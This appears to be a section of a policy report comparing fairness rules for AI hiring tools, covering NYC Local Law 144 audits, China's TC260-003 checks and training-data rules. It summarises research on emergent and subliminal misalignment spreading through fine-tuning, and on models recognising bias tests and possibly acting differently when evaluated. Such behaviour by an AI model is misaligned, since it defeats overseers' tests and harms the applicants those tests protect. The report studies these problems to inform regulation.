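Fine-tuning can also damage one safeguard while leaving most others intact. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on about 1,000 questions and answers on subjects where selecting by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. They then asked the models 1,000 questions about gender equality among people, including fairness at work. Another language model scored the answers for misalignment (conflict with human values) from 0 to 100. The table shows the share of answers that scored at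 least 70, and results on a general test of misalignment.

| Model | Gender equality, before | Gender equality, after | General test, before | General test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The general test would have missed nearly all of the change. Bakman and colleagues think the models applied a learned behavior from one context to another because they represented the two kinds of question similarly.

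The researchers designed the data to produce this effect. A language model wrote each training example together with a similar test question, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a company's own data would cause the problem. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers also report finding the effect with Dolly, an existing instruction-tuning dataset.

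Adding general safety examples to the privacy data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one, but adding good answers to privacy questions did. A developer would therefore need to know which safeguard was at risk, which is hard to learn from data that seem unrelated to it.

The gender experiment tested whether the models gave bad advice about equality, not whether they treated women and men differently. Other research concerns safety in general. For example, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't report any difference between groups.

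### Insecure code and owls

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of narrow training data having broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humanity. The training data contained no hateful text. A security expert could have found the flaws, but someone checking the data for bias against social groups would have had no reason to look for them.

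In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which even a careful reader may find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those lists. The student also came to prefer owls, though the lists never mentioned them. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in a similar way.

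The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting point, such as the same original model. Training the teacher to have the trait changes its weights slightly, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those numbers tends to change in the same direction.

Neither experiment was designed to measure differences in how models treat social groups. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that harmless-looking text raised Llama-3.1-8B's bias score against Muslims by 40 points. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

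### The limits of reading the data

Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict a model's behavior after training by inspecting the training data alone. This is a problem for the bias examination in Article 10 of the AI Act if a provider carries it out only by reading and counting. Someone examining the breeding dataset could confirm that every answer was suitable for farmers and still fail to foresee the advice the model would later give about employees.

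The evidence for this is stronger for safety than for fairness, because most of these experiments did not measure demographic bias. The researchers also built several of the datasets to cause harm. Taraghi and colleagues, whose results are the best guide to ordinary use, found a moderate loss of fairness that depended heavily on the model and the training method.

A provider can still learn useful things from its data if it also records where the data came from. Suppose the recruitment firm uses its licensed chat model to write extra job applications, then fine-tunes the same model on them. The model that wrote the applications and the model trained on them would share a starting point, which is the condition for subliminal learning. The firm might not be able to tell this from the text alone, but it could from a record of which model wrote it. The firm would also need to test the model on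 both hiring and general safety questions before and after fine-tuning.

### Hiring audits of current chat models

The best evidence on how chat models treat applicants comes from testing their decisions directly. Many recent tests found no gap between groups, or found that the models favoured the groups employers have historically rejected more often.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real American job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, and the model decided whether each should get a phone interview. The table shows the gaps for four of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male applicants.

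| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. They did not test that explanation, and the evidence for a change between generations depends on a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo.

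The gap can also change with the decision. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) also found a pay gap. The researchers gave five models, including the old GPT-3.5, male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same education, skills and work history. Each model acted once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert, and in all ten combinations the average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men.

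Part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" and the female versions used phrases such as "people manager". In a smaller test, Keita and colleagues kept these descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Men then got significantly higher estimates in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts.

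More detailed prompts can also change the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts included realistic hiring details. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no clear racial gaps in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They reused the hiring, lending and medical profiles that Morla and colleagues had tested, and had the models rate people, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, too small a difference to be clear. The tests ruled out all but a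 very small penalty for Black applicants in hiring rankings, but they were less sensitive for lending and triage.

Listing a candidate first raised their ranking by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as that for any racial group, or larger. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally every time, and usually identified the exercise as a test for bias when asked its purpose. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants' qualifications also varied.

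All of these audits used names or other explicit signs of identity, which developers may have worked hardest to correct for. Törnberg's experiments included both names and dialects. When only the names differed, all 19 models rated Black applicants slightly more hireable than white ones, by an average of 3 percentage points. The same models rated people who wrote in African American English 31 points less hireable. An employer that tested its recruitment tool only by changing names could conclude that it slightly favoured Black applicants, even though it marked down those whose cover letters were in African American English.

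## Rules that test outputs in New York City and China

New York City regulates hiring software by its results. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law has no requirements for training data. It sets no limit on disparities between groups, so an employer can comply with it despite publishing very unequal results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

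### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives this definition:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. In DCWP's example, a tool that screens résumés selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, who have the highest rate. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

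(170 / 390) / (412 / 797) = 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule.

The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so it does not measure whether the tool's decisions were correct. In Bargh and colleagues' invented bank, the classifier that satisfied equalized odds would score just under 0.8, while the one that preselected young defaulters far more often than long-career defaulters would score a perfect 1.

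When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

### Small groups and missing records

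DCWP's example includes 14 combinations of sex and race, and only one, Native American women, has a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. With so few applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the group's selection rate runs from roughly 18% to 65%.

Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary includes their reason, the number of applicants in the category and its selection rate. Native American women make up 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could leave out their ratio, the only one below 0.8.

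Many applicants do not state their race or sex, which makes the ratios for larger groups uncertain too. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much it could matter, the researchers imagined that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

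S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

DCWP's example has 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, rather than 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption and a milder one to the audits that included the number of unknown applicants. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% could have been.

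### Few published audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

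These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company can tell whether the law covers its software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could therefore avoid the law without changing its software by giving the tool's score and an interview equal weight. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

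Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue, whereas the fines for not publishing are at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had removed an audit with low ratios, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

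Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish.

In the later, larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit can report 23 ratios. If half of all audits had one low ratio each, only about 2% of the ratios would be low. Every low ratio involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

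### Choosing the test data

An audit must normally use records of real applicants, but the records may come from several employers who use the same tool. Pooling them gives the auditor more applicants from small groups but hides differences between employers, who may set different minimum scores. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had published the audit.

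Auditors may use other test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. They did so in about 16% of the reports. In some cases, the auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the results did not measure how the tool treats people. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the omission. The rules let auditors decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

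### Weak enforcement

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

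Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. This matters because an applicant usually can't know that an employer should have published an audit. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

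Enforcement in New York City may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, a new data-analysis division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The published studies of compliance all cover earlier periods.

The audit reports also can't show whether the law made hiring fairer. There are no comparable figures from before the law, and of the 25 audit reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

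### China's checks on training data and answers

China requires providers to check both the data and the outputs. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must act against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build and improve models, and run the service.

The Interim Measures contain no numerical tests. The national cybersecurity standards committee added these in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. It also covers both the training corpus and the model's answers. These are the main thresholds in the 2024 document:

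| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training corpus, checked by software | 10% of the corpus | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

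An item or answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five categories. The first is political content that violates "core socialist values". The second is discrimination, which includes nine risks: discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and any other kind. The other three cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services.

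The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each discrimination risk, but the pass rate is calculated across all the risks together. If a bank of 2,000 had exactly 50 questions about gender, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model may fail 100 questions in total, so it could give a discriminatory answer to every question about gender and still pass.

The limit on refusals is useful for fairness because, without it, a provider could pass the other tests by making the model avoid any mention of religion or ethnicity. The research on toxicity filters found that heavily filtered models can have a similar fault.

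The corpus check and the answer check both look for discriminatory content in one item at a time, so neither compares groups. An article about a male engineer has no discriminatory content, so a corpus in which nearly all engineers are men could pass with a perfect score. So could a model that always writes about male engineers. A model that suggests slightly lower salaries for women could also get a perfect score if each answer looks reasonable by itself. The checks are suited to catching insults and open prejudice, but they miss association bias and most unequal decisions.

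Data from these checks could help researchers judge whether rules about training data work, because providers measure a corpus and a model trained on it against the same list of risks. But the public register lists approved services without their scores, so outsiders can't compare the two results. Even a strong correlation between them would not prove that a cleaner corpus caused better answers.

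### Colorado's duty of care

The original text of Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to describe their training data and deployers to assess the systems' impact. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025, legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not match the duties that apply now.

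### Acting early and reaching the right company

The main attraction of data rules is that a developer can comply before the system has scored anyone. A New York audit based on historical data needs applicants whom the tool has already scored. If the audit finds a low ratio, some of those applicants may already have missed out on a job because of the tool.

Output tests can be run before a system is in use, however. Providers in China test answers before they register a service, and a hiring company could run a new tool on old applications without using the results. Early tests are less realistic because applicants and employers may behave differently once the tool is in use. But examining the training data early has the same weakness, and it also gives less direct evidence about the tool's decisions.

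Data rules also produce records that can help explain a bad result. An impact ratio of 0.7 could come from skewed past decisions, a proxy such as career gaps, or an employer's choice of minimum score, and each has a different remedy. If the developer has recorded where the labels came from and how it changed them, an investigator can start there. But someone has to read the records, and DCWP missed most of the possible problems in 32 short public summaries. A similar office seems unlikely to find a labelling fault in the documentation for a large dataset.

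Supporters of data rules can also point to a gap in Local Law 144. The law applies to employers, but most of them rent their tools from software companies. The employer and its auditor usually can't see the training data, and the employer can't retrain the model. A duty on the developer would apply to a company that can retrain it.

That argument is about who must follow a rule, and a lawmaker could require the software company to test outputs too. Public pressure may also influence developers, as it seems to have done after the Gender Shades audit of face analysis products. That pressure was possible because the researchers themselves tested the products and named them, whereas New York relies on employers to publish their own bad results.

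The case for data rules is strongest for small groups. With only 17 applications from Native American women, an auditor can't tell much about how a tool treats them, but a developer can still find out that the training data include almost none of them and collect more data on them. In the experiments with chest X-rays and rare languages, adding data from underrepresented groups improved the model's performance on those groups.

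A count can't show whether the labels are sound. Pooling records from many employers would make output tests of small groups more reliable, as long as the audit still reported separate results for each employer with enough applicants.

### Measuring the harm itself

Output rules test a model's results, which are what affect people. Rejection harms applicants whatever the training data looked like. An output test also covers causes of unfairness that nobody thought to look for in the data, such as the compression of a finished model, a badly worded instruction or an employer's minimum score.

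Output tests have a large advantage for products built on language models. The recruitment firm can't inspect the text its licensed model learned from, but it can still count how many people from each group the tool recommends. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also detect a loss of fairness that reviewing the new data would miss.

The usual objection to output tests is that they measure only what someone chose to test. Local Law 144 covers race and sex but not age or disability, so a tool could pass every required comparison and still reject most older applicants. Even for race, an audit that changes only names can miss the dialect bias that Törnberg found. Data rules that require developers to look for biases in general are broader on paper, but in practice developers still have to decide which groups and associations to count.

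Testing by group also requires data about groups. Much of the uncertainty in New York's audits comes from applicants who did not state their race. In the EU, Article 4a permits the use of such data but doesn't make applicants supply it.

### Gaming the tests

A company that knows the measure can improve its score without treating people more fairly. An employer with a low impact ratio could advance some unqualified candidates from the disadvantaged group and reject them at the next stage. An auditor could try several periods or minimum scores and report the best result. Gerchick and colleagues call this risk "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with researchers who repeat an analysis until they get a significant result. A developer could also train a chat model on questions like those in the test.

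Vohra and Ravikiran found that models can usually recognise an obvious bias test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Data rules are at least as easy to game as output tests. Görge and colleagues' basic word-swapping improved the score for religion while getting most of the sentences wrong. A provider could also duplicate its few records from a minority until the totals look equal. These tricks may be harder to catch than a false test result, because an outsider can repeat an output test on a public product but can rarely see the data.

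Better test design would prevent some of the gaming. A regulator could keep its questions secret, change them often and choose the sample itself. It could also require real records from a period fixed in advance, and ask for results at each stage of hiring. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send audits to a central public archive in a standard format and keep the old versions. This would make selective reporting easier to spot, but employers could still decide that the law doesn't cover them. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to define the law's scope by what the software does rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives the score.

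### Disclosure and evaluation for general-purpose models

The arguments so far assume that somebody knows what the system is for. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, consider models whose makers can't know how they will be used. They argue that lawmakers should not require a particular fair result, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because what counts as fair depends on how a model is used. They also reject the idea that carefully selecting training data can ensure fairness, since researchers know little about how a developer's early choices affect later uses.

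They propose separate duties for the two kinds of company:

- Providers, who make a model available to others, should study how choices in development affect fairness. They should also disclose whom they supply, or at least give outside researchers enough information to do these studies.
- Deployers, who build the model into a product or use it in their own work, should disclose information about their users and any personalisation. They should also test for unfairness in the model, in the decisions people make with it and in its wider effects on society.

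Speech recognition shows why the second duty goes beyond the model. If a model makes more mistakes with African American speakers, tests of its outputs can measure the disparity. But if a court uses its transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record and affect a judgment. Testing the model alone would not show how often that happens or whether a clerk corrects the errors.

The proposal would produce the evidence most lacking for large models. For example, a provider that trained smaller models with and without a correction could report whether the benefit lasted through fine-tuning. However, information doesn't oblige anybody to act. Raman and colleagues accept this and cite cases in which publicity led companies to change or withdraw a product. New York's experience is less encouraging, because many companies could avoid publishing. Disclosure duties would need a clear scope and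 a regulator willing to look for missing reports.

Such tests would also cost money. Raman and colleagues want to avoid overburdening smaller companies, but a small recruitment firm can harm its applicants as much as a large one can. Exempting the small firm would leave its treatment of applicants untested, while requiring it to do full research would be unrealistic. A basic comparison of outcomes by group may be a reasonable minimum for any company that makes such decisions.

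### Agents that keep making decisions

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make a yearly test less useful. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act does too little about the fairness of agents' decisions, and argues that occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents and step in when necessary. If this is right, checks for bias have to continue while the agent works.

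Their opening example is about reliability rather than discrimination, but it shows why one successful test is not enough. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*.

A recruitment agent could treat people unfairly in ways that an audit of its rankings would miss. It might search for candidates online, contact some of them, and change its search according to who replies. If it rarely contacts older people, those it skips never become applicants, so they do not appear in the selection rates. A rule about training data would also miss this if the pattern came from the agent's own recent results. To detect it, the employer would need a log of whom the agent found, contacted and dropped at each stage.

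Continuous checks have their own problems. Suppose a company tests a perfectly fair agent every month, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the monthly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The company could adjust for this by requiring stronger evidence each month, but would then take longer to notice a real disparity in a small group. It would also have to keep demographic data for as long as it ran the tests, which the deletion rule in Article 4a makes difficult in the EU.

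### Linking data checks to output tests

A rule that combines output tests with checks of the training data can use each where it is strongest. Suppose the recruitment firm tests its tool and finds that it recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, an impact ratio of 0.7. The firm then examines its past applications and finds that recruiters scored women with career gaps more harshly than men with similar gaps. It replaces those scores with later job performance, retrains the tool and repeats the same test on applications kept out of training. If the ratio doesn't change, or if the tool now rejects more good candidates, the firm has to look for another cause.

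China's rules require checks of both the corpus and the model's answers, but a provider can pass each check without showing that a change in the corpus affected the answers. The recruitment firm's second test would show whether it did, and a regulator that collected such results from many firms could learn which data corrections work.
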